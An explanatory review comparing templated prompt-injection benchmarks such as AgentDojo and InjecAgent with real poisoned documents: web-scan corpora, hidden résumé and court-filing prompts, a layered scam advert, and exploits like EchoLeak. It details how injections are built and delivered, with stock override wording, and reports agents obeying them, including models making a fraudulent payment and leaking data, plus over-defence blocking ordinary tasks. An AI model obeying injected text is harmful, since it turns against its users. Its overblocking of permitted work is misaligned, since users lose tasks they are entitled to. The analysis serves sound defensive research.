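# Templated prompt-injection benchmarks and real poisoned documents: what the scores of defences show

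## How a templated prompt-injection benchmark is built

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM), a system that reads text and continues it with an answer or a command to another program. The attacker inserts instructions into that text, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user or the application's developer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in content that the model will read later, such as a web page or an email, and the model obeys them as if they came from the user or developer. A poisoned document is any page, file, message or tool output that contains such instructions.

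Indirect prompt injection is the main worry with agents, which are LLMs with access to tools that fetch pages, send mail or move money. An agent that summarises an inbox, for example, has to read whatever strangers have sent. Researchers have proposed many defences and tested most of them on a handful of benchmarks that combine stock user tasks with stock attack wordings. How well a good score predicts that a defence will work against documents written by real attackers depends heavily on how the benchmarks work.

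### Why a model can take data for instructions

An LLM reads its input as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) represents that input as a context $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), $u$ is the user's message and $d$ is data such as web pages and tool outputs. Developers train the model to follow $s$ and $u$ and to treat $d$ as material to work on. But any token in the sequence, including those in $d$, can influence what the model does next. Vendors' documents rank the parts by authority, with web pages and tool outputs at the bottom. Models have learned to follow that ranking to some degree, but their architecture doesn't enforce it.

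Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, put the same idea in a form that makes tests easy to build. A user's task has an instruction $s^t$ and data $x^t$, and the model $f$ returns $f(s^t \oplus x^t)$, where $\oplus$ joins two strings. The attacker cannot change $s^t$ but can replace $x^t$ with a compromised version $\tilde{x}$, and the attack succeeds if the model then carries out the attacker's task. In the paper's running example, a job applicant adds a line to a résumé, in white letters on a white background, that tells the screening program to answer yes.

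Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injections but are different. A jailbreak targets the model's own safety training to get content the model would normally refuse to produce. An injection is meant to override someone else's instructions, and the request may be harmless in another setting.

### Four families of defence

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, sort the defences into prompting, training (which they call alignment), filtering and system-level restriction.

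Prompting changes only the text around the data. One method repeats the user's request after every tool output. Another marks off untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside it. Both need few resources and work with models whose internals the developer cannot access. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested both on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. Repeating the request cut the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal, from 58% to 28%. Marking the data cut it to 42%.

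Some defences train the model to resist injection. StruQ puts the query and the data in separate parts of the input and trains the model to answer only the query. SecAlign shows the model pairs of good and bad responses to poisoned data and trains it to prefer the good ones. OpenAI's Instruction Hierarchy trains the model to prioritise instructions according to their source. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) retested all three in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* and found that each remained vulnerable even to previously published attacks. The StruQ and SecAlign models had also lost a good deal of general ability.

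Filtering puts another model between the data and the agent. Often this is a detector, a small classifier that labels text as containing an injection or not. Well-known detectors include PromptGuard, PIGuard and a model from the company ProtectAI. PromptArmor instead uses an LLM to find the suspect passage and cut it out, so that the agent can still use the rest. Another variant, known-answer detection, asks a model to repeat a secret string and adds the data to that request. If the model does not return the string, it has probably followed an injection in the data. Any filter can miss an injection or flag clean text, and false alarms can keep the agent from finishing its tasks. In tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues with no attack under way, a GPT-4o agent finished 83% of its tasks without a detector and 41% with one. Blocking or ignoring harmless material that a task needs is called over-defence.

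System-level restriction limits what the model can do if it is fooled. The simplest version is a tool filter, where the agent picks the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted. An agent summarising mail, for example, keeps the tool for reading mail but not the one for sending it. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that this lowered the ASR to 7.5%. The filter cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of their cases. CaMeL, a more elaborate system, translates the user's request into a program in advance and controls which data may flow where. It brings the ASR on the same benchmark to about zero.

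### One test case, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to test a household assistant that can read web pages and edit a calendar. The researcher starts by writing a user task: "Find out when the Millbrook swimming pool opens on Saturday and put the time in my calendar." The pool is fictional, so the researcher also writes the tool output the assistant will receive when it looks up the pool. This output contains a table of opening hours, a price list and a few visitors' comments.

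The researcher next chooses the insertion point, the place in the tool output where the attack will go. A stranger could plausibly write a comment but could not edit the opening hours, so the researcher replaces the text of one comment with a placeholder. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) follows the same rule. In a record of doctors' reviews, it puts the placeholder in the text of the review, never in the reviewer's name or the star rating. The agent also has to reach the insertion point. AgentDojo stores the correct sequence of tool calls for each user task, partly so that researchers can put attacks in items the agent will open.

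The payload states what the attacker wants done, which in this example is to add an event called "Buy turnips" on Sunday at noon. The payload must be complete. Otherwise, an agent that only stops to ask for a missing detail is counted as having resisted the attack. Zhan and colleagues drafted their payloads with GPT-4, found that about 30% lacked some detail that the tool required, such as the currency for a sale, and rewrote those by hand. AgentDojo's harness can also run a payload by itself as an ordinary request to check whether the agent can carry it out (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

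The wrapper is reusable wording placed around the payload that is supposed to make the model obey. It might be a sentence claiming that the message comes from the calendar's owner and that the errand takes priority. The wrapper deliberately omits the specifics of the payload and the document, so the same sentence can be used with any payload in any document. A short program inserts the wrapper and payload at the placeholder, and then the agent runs.

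The last part of the benchmark is a pair of success checks. One function checks the user's task by comparing the calendar before and after the run and looking for a Saturday event with the right opening time. Another checks the attacker's task by looking for a Sunday entry about turnips. The agent can complete both tasks or neither.

### From a few parts to hundreds of cases

Once the parts are separate, a program can pair every user task with every payload. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks for AgentDojo in four simulated settings, or suites, and paired each task with every payload in its suite. Workspace had 40 user tasks and 6 payloads, Slack 21 and 5, Travel 20 and 7, and Banking 16 and 9. That gives 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 security cases. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI) later wrote more Workspace payloads about mass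 data theft, which, according to its *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), have since been added to the original benchmark. Workspace now has 14 payloads and 560 cases, 320 more than before, which brings the whole benchmark to 949 cases.

The benchmark's 949 cases are built from 35 attacker goals, and most published runs use the same wrapper for every goal. The cases are therefore far from being 949 independent attacks.

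Three other benchmarks from the same period follow the same design with different components. Open-Prompt-Injection, from Liu and colleagues, uses seven standard language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, without agents or tools. Each task serves as both the user's task and the attacker's, which makes 49 combinations. Each combination has 100 texts on either side, giving 10,000 possible pairs, and Liu and colleagues sampled 100 of these to save money. They tried five attack wordings: the bare payload, a line break before it, an instruction to disregard earlier instructions, a fake answer to make the first task seem finished, and all of these together, called the Combined Attack.

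InjecAgent pairs each of 17 user cases with each of 62 payloads, giving 1,054 test cases. Each case is run twice, once with the bare payload and once with the payload behind a fixed wrapper that is the same for every case. InjecAgent assumes that the agent has already called the right tool, and tests only how the agent responds to the poisoned output rather than simulating a whole session. With GPT-4 as the agent, the attacks worked 24% of the time without the wrapper and 47% with it.

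*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers a broader range of attacks, including attacks on the agent's memory and system prompt. In its indirect-injection tests, a payload appended to a tool's response tells the agent to use a particular attack tool, which the attacker has already added to the agent's toolkit. The attack counts as successful if the agent uses that tool.

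| Benchmark | Parts crossed | Cases | Attack wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (2023) | 7 user tasks × 7 injected tasks | 49 combinations, 100 sampled pairs in each | 5 |
| InjecAgent (2024) | 17 user cases × 62 payloads | 1,054 in each of two settings | 2 |
| AgentDojo (2024) | 97 user tasks × 5 to 14 payloads, by suite | 949 (629 at first) | 1 in most runs; others available |
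| ASB (2024) | 50 agent tasks in 10 scenarios, 400 attack tasks | 400, by the count of Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 5 |

Early work in the field relied on these four benchmarks, and they are still used. AgentDojo is the most established. *SecPO* (2026), *RAISED* (2026) and *Heads of Security* (2026), all defence papers from October 2026, report results on it, as does *DefenseComposer* (2026) from November. *RAISED* also uses InjecAgent. Open-Prompt-Injection is now used mostly for its wording. *PIArena* (2026), a newer testing platform, uses the Combined Attack to represent hand-written attacks. Li and colleagues still count ASB among the three most prevalent agent benchmarks. Recent papers seldom rely on the old tests alone and add newer ones such as DTap, WASP or AgentDyn. AgentDyn has 60 user tasks and 28 payloads, and it pairs each task with every payload in the same suite to produce 560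 cases.

### The three scores

Write $U$ for the set of user tasks and $C$ for the set of security cases, each a pair of a user task $u$ and a payload $p$. Let $S(u,p)$ be 1 if the agent completes the user's task with that payload present and 0 if it does not, with $S(u,\varnothing)$ for a run without any attack. Let $A(u,p)$ be 1 if the attacker's goal is reached. Then

$$\text{benign utility} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} S(u,\varnothing)$$

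$$\text{utility under attack} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(u,p) \in C} S(u,p)$$

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(u,p) \in C} A(u,p)$$

Take five user tasks and two payloads, which make ten cases, with these invented results:

| User task | Solved with no attack | Payload 1: user's task / attacker's goal | Payload 2: user's task / attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes / no | yes / no |
| B | yes | yes / no | yes / yes |
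| C | yes | yes / no | no / yes |
| D | yes | yes / no | no / yes |
| E | no | no / no | no / no |

Benign utility is 4/5, or 80%. The agent completes the user's task in six of the ten attacked cases, so utility under attack is 60%. The attacker succeeds in three, so the ASR is 30%.

These figures depend on how the metrics are defined. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack more strictly, as solving the user's task without adversarial side effects. Case B with payload 2 then no longer counts, and the figure is 50%. Zhan and colleagues prefer an ASR that excludes invalid outputs. If the agent's output for task E was garbled in both attacked cases, the ASR rises to 3/8, or 37.5%, under that measure. The average also hides the difference between payload 1, which never worked, and payload 2, which worked three times in five. Real results can be just as uneven. Against GPT-4o,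 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack suite succeeded 92% of the time, while one Travel payload never succeeded.

An ASR means little without utility figures, because an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. In the ASB results, Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average ASR of the thirteen models, at 19%, but it completed none of its ordinary tasks.

### Why researchers use templates

The best reason to use a template is that researchers can change one part of a case and know that any change in the score comes from that part, apart from random variation. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the names in their wrapper and held the rest fixed. Addressing the user and the model correctly raised the attack success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, while getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. Poisoned emails collected from real inboxes could not have shown this as clearly, because they would differ from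 each other in many ways.

Templates also let different groups run the same attack, though their results can still differ. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, compares its results with those on the original leaderboard. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, the two ASRs are close, at 8.5% and 7.3%. For GPT-4o they are 31.4% and 47.7%, even with the same wrapper and model version. Differences in the surrounding code are a likely cause.

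Static attacks, whose text is fixed before the defence is tested, also take fewer resources to run than adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the defended system behaves. *SecPO* ran its static attack on all the tasks in AgentDojo's four suites and its adaptive attacks on 80 pairs of user task and payload.

Automatic scoring is the least obvious advantage of a templated benchmark and possibly the most important. Researchers who write the injected instruction know exactly what it should make the agent do, such as add a particular calendar entry, so a few lines of code can check whether the agent did it. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against having another LLM judge the transcripts in AgentDojo because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

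*AgentDojo* presents its benchmark as a framework to which others would add new attacks, rather than a fixed set, and warns that it is easy to make a weak defence that stops any particular attack. Its default wrapper has nonetheless become a standard test. *SecPO* and *Heads of Security* both use it, and it is the only attack that comes with the Inspect Evals version.

### Three readings of a low attack success rate

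If a paper reports that a new defence lowers the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 1%, a reader might draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the defence is better than its rivals, that it will protect an agent from the poisoned documents now in circulation, or that it will withstand a determined attacker.

The benchmark was made to compare defences, and it provides reasonably good evidence for that when every defence is tested on the same tasks, but often they are not. *Heads of Security* leaves out between two and five Workspace tasks, depending on the model, because they can exceed the model's context window. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks on top of AgentDojo, drops the entire Workspace suite. A ranking may also not hold on another benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that repeating the user's request cut GPT-4o's ASR on AgentDojo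 from 58% to 28% but left it unchanged at 69% on ASB.

Researchers chose the benchmark's wordings and payloads because they were known to work, were easy to check, or covered a type of harm. They did not sample them from the poisoned documents in circulation, so the score alone cannot show how well a defence protects against those documents. A 1% ASR would carry over if real poisoned documents resembled the templates in the ways that matter to the defence, but the benchmark does not test whether they do. The ASR on real documents could be higher if they are subtler than the templates, or lower if they are cruder and easier to resist.

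A static test gives the least support to the strongest claim, the one about a determined attacker. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog from 2025, shows how much difference such an attacker can make. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against that model on some of the Workspace user tasks and tried them on others that they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. On a set of five payloads, the average success rate also rose from 57% with a single attempt to 80% when the attacker could make 25.

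## Poisoned documents found in the world

For a long time there were few real poisoned documents to compare with the templates. The known cases were mostly curiosities, such as a line in a résumé or a joke on a personal website. In 2026 several groups searched the web for injections in bulk, and more cases were found in courts and commercial products. Most of the injections from the web searches are crude, and many were written by website owners who want AI companies to leave their pages alone. The cases from courts and commercial products look rather different.

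### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most detailed count is by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They took about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is roughly one website.)

The researchers searched for phrases because running a machine-learning detector over that many pages would have taken too much computing. They collected known attack phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then substituted synonyms for the main words to produce 3,963 search strings. They also searched for these phrases through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines and so reach servers that no web page links to.

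The search produced 31,206 matches, which the researchers had to filter because a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. They counted a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an automated reader, rather than describing or quoting one. They grouped matches with the same phrase, surroundings and position in the page, inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn the common harmless types, extended those labels to similar pages, and reviewed the rest by hand. Of the 27,860 matches from Common Crawl, 12,075 (43%) met the criterion.

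They made one exception, for HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before the page. They accepted every match in a header, because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there. About half of the final corpus was accepted under this rule, so "manually validated" doesn't quite describe all of it, though the rule seems safe.

The researchers found 15,387 injections in total, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The paper's abstract compares that total with the 1.2 billion URLs, but 3,312 of the injections came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers had searched specifically for matching pages. Only the Common Crawl results can be used to estimate prevalence. In Common Crawl, injections appeared on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, and on 285 hosts, about one in 87,000. They were rarer among the 10,000 most popular sites and most concentrated among sites ranked between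 100,000 and a million, so an agent's exposure depends on the popularity of the sites it visits.

### A few wordings, copied widely

Khodayari and colleagues replaced numbers and other variable parts with placeholders and grouped injections that shared most of their words. This left 363 wordings, of which 54 account for 95% of all cases and 144 occur only once. The most common wording, an instruction to ignore the model's existing instructions and return random numbers, appears 3,504 times.

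This repetition has two causes. Sometimes one site owner has put the same line on every page. Of the ten wordings found on the most pages, four each appear on a single host, and a fifth appears on two. Other wordings have spread from site to site. The one about random numbers is on 373 hosts, and an instruction to repeat a fixed string endlessly is on 1,018.

That last figure may be misleading, because the counts for the wording (1,023 injections on 1,018 hosts) are almost identical to those for a header named X-LLM (1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts). Both counts probably describe the same thing, perhaps a setting that many servers share. If so, one copied line accounts for half of the hosts in the corpus. The 15,387 injections are no more independent of each other than AgentDojo's 949 cases are.

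### What the injections are for

Two researchers labelled each group of similar injections by purpose, and an injection could have more than one label.

| Purpose | Injections | Share of all | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
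| Promotion | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Data theft | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and the protection of content as defensive. The host counts for the two categories add up to 3,659 in a corpus of 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 hosts carry both labels. The disruption is nearly always a demand for meaningless output, and one of the paper's examples combines such a demand with a notice about training AI on the site's content. For a website owner who objects to scraping, spoiling the scraper's output is a form of defence, so the "offensive" label makes the web look more hostile than it is.

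In the Common Crawl part, the site's operator wrote 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that third parties had posted on a platform, such as job adverts, and 2% were in users' comments. In the usual benchmark case, a stranger adds the injection to a small part of an otherwise legitimate document, like the visitor's comment on the Millbrook swimming pool page. At most about a fifth of the injections on the open web fit that description.

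Bot detection is also mostly defensive. The owner of a job advert or sign-up form may include an instruction for any AI to use a particular phrase in its answer, so that the owner can spot automated applicants. Some page owners instead set a trap by instructing the agent to contact a particular address.

The promotional injections contain praise for a product, demands for good reviews, or claims that a page is the only reliable source on its subject. Of the 542 that contain demands for citation, 541 seem to come from a single host, which would therefore account for over a third of all promotional injections.

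Data theft is almost absent from the real documents, and the 13 cases are plain requests for a system prompt or a secret key. AgentDojo has 320 test cases about mass data theft, which is reasonable for a benchmark because a rare attack can still be the most damaging.

### Where the text sits

About 70% of the injections are in places that browsers never display. Over half of all the injections are in HTTP headers, and others are in comments in the page's code, in metadata, and in structured data that site owners supply for search engines. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages with the remaining 4,608 injections in a browser. Page styling concealed 2,703 of these, for example by matching the text to its background or covering it with another element. Another 236 were visible to a human visitor, and most of the rest had disappeared.

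Many of these injections would never reach a model. An agent that receives only the text extracted from a page doesn't get the HTTP headers, so about half the corpus could not affect it. Templated benchmarks don't test whether an attack would reach the model, because they put it directly into the model's input.

Most of the injections are also old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 66% of the pages with a copy from a year before already contained an injection. The people who wrote them had apparently left them in place while the models changed. But the sample includes only pages that still had an injection in October 2025, so it is weak evidence of how long injections usually last. Injections in ordinary page elements seem to disappear sooner. A third of them had gone by January, often because a job listing had closed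 or a form had changed.

### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task directly, and they advise defenders to deal with such override patterns first. But they built their search strings from known attacks, with direct override among the main patterns, so a figure near 99% was to be expected. The search also partly explains why the injections are concentrated in 54 wordings, because it would usually miss an injection worded in a new way.

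They call their count a lower bound for explicit text injections and leave open how much lies above it. Several kinds of poisoned document would escape:

- An implicit injection gives no recognisable order. A false notice on a hotel's page that bookings have moved to another site could redirect an agent without using any phrase on the list.
- Obfuscated text spells its instructions with look-alike letters or invisible characters, or encodes them so that a plain text search finds nothing.
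- Text in other languages is largely out of reach of English search strings.
- Selectively served text appears only when the site recognises a particular AI agent. Common Crawl's own crawler would receive a clean page.

The crawl also omits images and nearly everything behind a login. The lack of content behind logins is the most serious gap for a comparison with benchmarks, because AgentDojo's suites simulate email, workplace chat, travel booking and banking. We can learn very little from public web pages about what strangers send to people's inboxes.

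So the search does establish that the open web holds a large stock of formulaic injections. It cannot establish that most injections are formulaic.

### Google's scan and the security companies' reports

Google published a similar study in April 2026, using monthly Common Crawl snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its researchers also began with a phrase search. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each passage and whether it looked out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. These extra checks help discard tutorials, which made up most of the matches, but cannot recover anything the phrase search missed.

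Google's researchers found much the same kinds of injection as in the larger corpus: pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests to add context to summaries, promotion of businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page lured agents to another page that never finishes loading. The researchers also found a few attempts at data theft and some commands to delete a user's files, most of which looked like individuals' experiments or pranks. They saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

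The most quoted number from the study is a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also does not say whether it adjusted for the varying size of the snapshots. The rise may well be real, but this figure is not enough to support a forecast.

The security companies see other parts of the web. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, draws on data collected by its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports what Forcepoint researchers found by searching public sites for familiar trigger phrases. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, describes two campaigns that Zscaler investigated.

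| Investigator | What it could see | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl edition, plus targeted searches | 15,387 injections, with counts by purpose and place |
| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots | Categories and a 32% rise, without counts |
| Unit 42 | Palo Alto Networks' own data | Twelve described cases and percentages, without totals |
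| Forcepoint | Public sites with trigger phrases | Ten payloads |
| Zscaler | Two campaigns | How each worked, and tests on 26 models |

All three companies sell products or services meant to protect against such attacks. Google also sells AI models, and Unit 42's article names several Palo Alto Networks products. These interests are a reason to be wary of how the companies describe the attacks, more than of what they report observing. Unit 42 prints the addresses of the sites it describes, so others can check them. But it grades severity by what the attacker wants, because it has little information on which attacks succeed. A hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database therefore ranks as "critical", although Google considered a similar command unlikely to work.

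We also can't add the companies' finds together, because Unit 42 and Forcepoint both describe a page with instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, and it is probably the same page. Forcepoint's researcher took the exact sum and steps as a sign that the payload was ready for use rather than a probe. I would put less weight on those details, since someone testing an agent or joking about one also has to name a sum and a recipient.

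The sources also disagree. Visible plain text was the most common form of delivery in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues could confirm only 236 visible cases among more than 15,000. Different sources of pages might explain this, but it is hard to know without Unit 42's totals. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that wordings shared across sites pointed to organised tooling. The larger corpus suggests that at least some of the sharing comes from website owners copying each other.

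Zscaler's two cases are harder to dismiss. In one, attackers made a page that looked like documentation for a Python library and pushed it up the search results, where a coding agent might find it. In hidden text, they told the agent that it needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and explained how to pay for it in cryptocurrency. The other case was a site that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one.

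Zscaler ran its own agent on the sites with 26 models, and Mascellino reports that four made the fraudulent payment. Two others classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no genuine one for comparison. These sandboxed tests do not show that anyone lost money. Still, four failures in 26 is a poor result against an attack already on the web. The request for payment also fits the agent's job, since a programmer may need a licence key to get code working, so an attack like this has much less need of a stock phrase telling the model to forget its instructions.

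### Documents written for one reader

Most of the injected text in the web scans is written for any AI that reads it. Other poisoned documents are written to get a particular decision from a particular reader, such as a job offer or a favourable ruling.

Job applicants' résumés are the best-known example. In September 2025, Akdemir and Levy, researchers at the job site Indeed, published thirteen snippets from real résumés in *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*. Eleven tell the model to ignore or disregard something, and most of those then declare the candidate excellent. In every case the researchers identified, the applicant had used very small white type. Many of the phrases circulate online as tips for job seekers, so templated injections occur in real documents as well as in benchmarks. Akdemir and Levy do not say how many résumés they searched,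 so we cannot estimate from their examples how common the practice is.

To test defences, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 write ten injections inspired by the real ones, edited them, and inserted them into résumés. Several are long appeals to pity involving sick or bereaved applicants, and one threatens the model with termination, whereas the real snippets are mostly one-line commands. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted all ten without help, and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini resisted all ten with suitable precautions. These results are encouraging for 2025 models, but they come from generated injections, even though the researchers had real poisoned documents available.

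Success is also harder to score here than in AgentDojo, where a program can check for a calendar entry. A résumé injection is meant to raise a rating, and the applicant might have deserved a high rating anyway. Akdemir and Levy therefore compared how often the model gave its lowest score across the set of résumés, with and without the injection.

Some academics have hidden prompts in their papers asking for positive reviews, according to a July 2025 *Guardian* report that Unit 42 cites as an earlier case. Such a prompt can work only if a reviewer gives the manuscript to an AI system.

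On July 24, 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a court motion in Connecticut with hidden text telling any AI model to agree with the filing, according to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*. The text was white and in 3-point type, as 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* emphasizes that the text was found by a person who noticed something odd about the document, not by a detector. The plaintiff continued after a warning, according to eDiscovery Today's *A Pro Se Party Tried Prompt Injection. The Court Was Not Amused* (2026), and the judge imposed a sanction in August.

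OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) notes that the attack could not have worked because the court does not use AI. The plaintiff must now file on paper, according to a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on Schneier's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (2026). Paper filing is a good defence against invisible text, but it does not scale.

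A Brazilian case had a more realistic target, because the labour court involved, in Bahia, does use an AI system, called Galileu. A lawyer hid a prompt for Galileu in a legal document. The system detected the attempt and the court fined the lawyer, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).

Some attackers who write for a single kind of AI reader are skilled. In December 2025 Unit 42 reported a scam advert for "military glasses" whose page contained hidden text instructing AI systems that review adverts to approve it. The page contained 24 separate attempts to deliver this message, using invisible text, look-alike letters, several languages, and encoded instructions that appear only after the page has loaded. The attacker had labelled the layers of the attack in the code.

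This page paired one payload with many wrappers, whereas AgentDojo reuses one wrapper. Using many wrappers makes sense for an attacker who cannot see the defence and needs only one attempt to get through. A detector that catches 23 of the 24 attempts might still let the advert pass if its owner removes only the flagged text. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working advert checker.

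Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company, which sells security services, found scripts on its platform with hidden instructions for the AI systems it uses to detect malicious code. These instructions targeted the defence itself, and any filter built on an LLM could be targeted in the same way.

### Exploits against particular products

Some poisoned documents exploit how a single product works. The best known is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and files. The attack, which the security company Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, could extract private data without the user clicking on anything. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the injected text gave the model a pretext for the request and was worded to get past the detector Microsoft had deployed. A benchmark's stock wrapper is not written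 to evade a particular detector.

Damianakis and Psounis examined EchoLeak and twelve other attacks disclosed between 2024 and 2026. They separated each injection's construction (how its wording influences the model) from its delivery (how the text reaches the model and stays hidden from people). The wording was usually simple. All thirteen attacks contained a direct instruction, and five also imitated a trusted source, as in an attack on Slack's AI assistant that included a fake error message. Only one disguised the text of the instruction itself, or two counting known variants.

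In many of the incidents, the method of delivery was decisive. An attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, put a plain instruction in a source code comment, which was enough to let an attacker run commands on the programmer's machine. Other attackers hid text in HTML comments, or had the assistant display an image whose web address contained the stolen data, so that loading the image sent the data out.

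A templated benchmark keeps the delivery of the attack fixed and varies at most the wording, which may be the part that mattered least in these exploits. Its scores also don't reflect whether an application refuses to load images from unknown addresses, although this could stop a real theft even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

Thirteen incidents is a small sample, and Damianakis and Psounis note that it leans towards systems connected to tools. It also includes only attacks that someone chose to disclose. Security researchers found and published several of them, including EchoLeak, so the sample shows what attacks were possible against these products, but not how often criminals carried them out.

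### Three populations

"Real poisoned documents" thus covers at least three populations, and a defence could do well on one and badly on another.

*Mass web text* is the material in the large scans. Site operators write most of it, with no particular agent in mind, and seldom revise it. In 5,200 test runs by Khodayari and colleagues, models rarely obeyed a sample of this text. A defence that recognises stock phrases should catch much of it, but that may help little if the model would have ignored the text anyway. The defence may also block instructions that an agent should follow, such as the directive at the start of Unit 42's own article, which tells AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not follow them.

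People write *self-interested documents* to get a favourable decision from a known type of reader. The wording ranges from phrases copied off the internet to the 24 layers of the glasses advert. The author usually controls the whole document and is entitled to submit it, so the system cannot refuse to read it. The harm is often a biased judgement, which a tool filter cannot block because it involves no forbidden action.

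*Targeted exploits* are attacks on a particular product by someone who has studied what it reads, which tools it has and how data can leave it. Of the real attacks, their goals are the most similar to the data theft and unauthorised actions in agent benchmarks, but their methods differ the most, because the attacker can keep testing until something works. Zscaler's fake documentation page falls between this group and mass web text, because any coding agent could read the public page but its story was written for the task the agent would be doing. No one has a census of targeted exploits. Web crawls are a poor way to find them, and a company that finds one in its own product has reasons to keep quiet until it has fixed the problem.

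## How much of the attack space the templates cover

The cases in a templated benchmark share a few wrappers, so the number of cases does not measure the range of attacks the benchmark covers. To measure that range, researchers need a way to tell whether two wrappers are different attacks or the same attack reworded.

### Six ways to construct an injection

*PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which also compares the thirteen disclosed exploits, sorts injections by their construction (wording and format). Its categories leave out delivery, the attacker's goal and how the attacker found the text.

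The classification divides a model's handling of an instruction into six decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks the instruction against others, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in light of the situation, and chooses the form of its response. This is a simplified account of behaviour and is not meant to describe what happens inside the network. Each decision depends on a different part of the injected text, which an attacker can change without changing the payload. The table below applies the six resulting classes to the payload from the swimming pool example, which adds an event called "Buy turnips" to a calendar.

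| Class | What the attacker changes | The turnip payload in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A direct order to add the event |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The order laid out like a notice from the calendar program |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | The order in another language or with altered letters |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A plea that dinner will be ruined without turnips |
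| Scenario framing | The situation | A claim that the assistant is playing a calendar-filling game |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A demand that the reply contain a confirmation and no questions |

An attack can belong to several classes at once. AgentDojo's default wrapper adds a step to the user's task (instruction manipulation), sits inside a tag that presents it as a notice to the model (structural spoofing), and is worded as a message from the user (social engineering).

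Some of the boundaries between classes are unintuitive. A claim of authority counts as social engineering in ordinary prose but as structural spoofing in a fake system tag. White text in a résumé is not obfuscation, because the model still receives ordinary words and only the human reader misses them. Obfuscation covers much more than secret codes and odd characters, since it includes rewording an instruction or writing it as data or program code.

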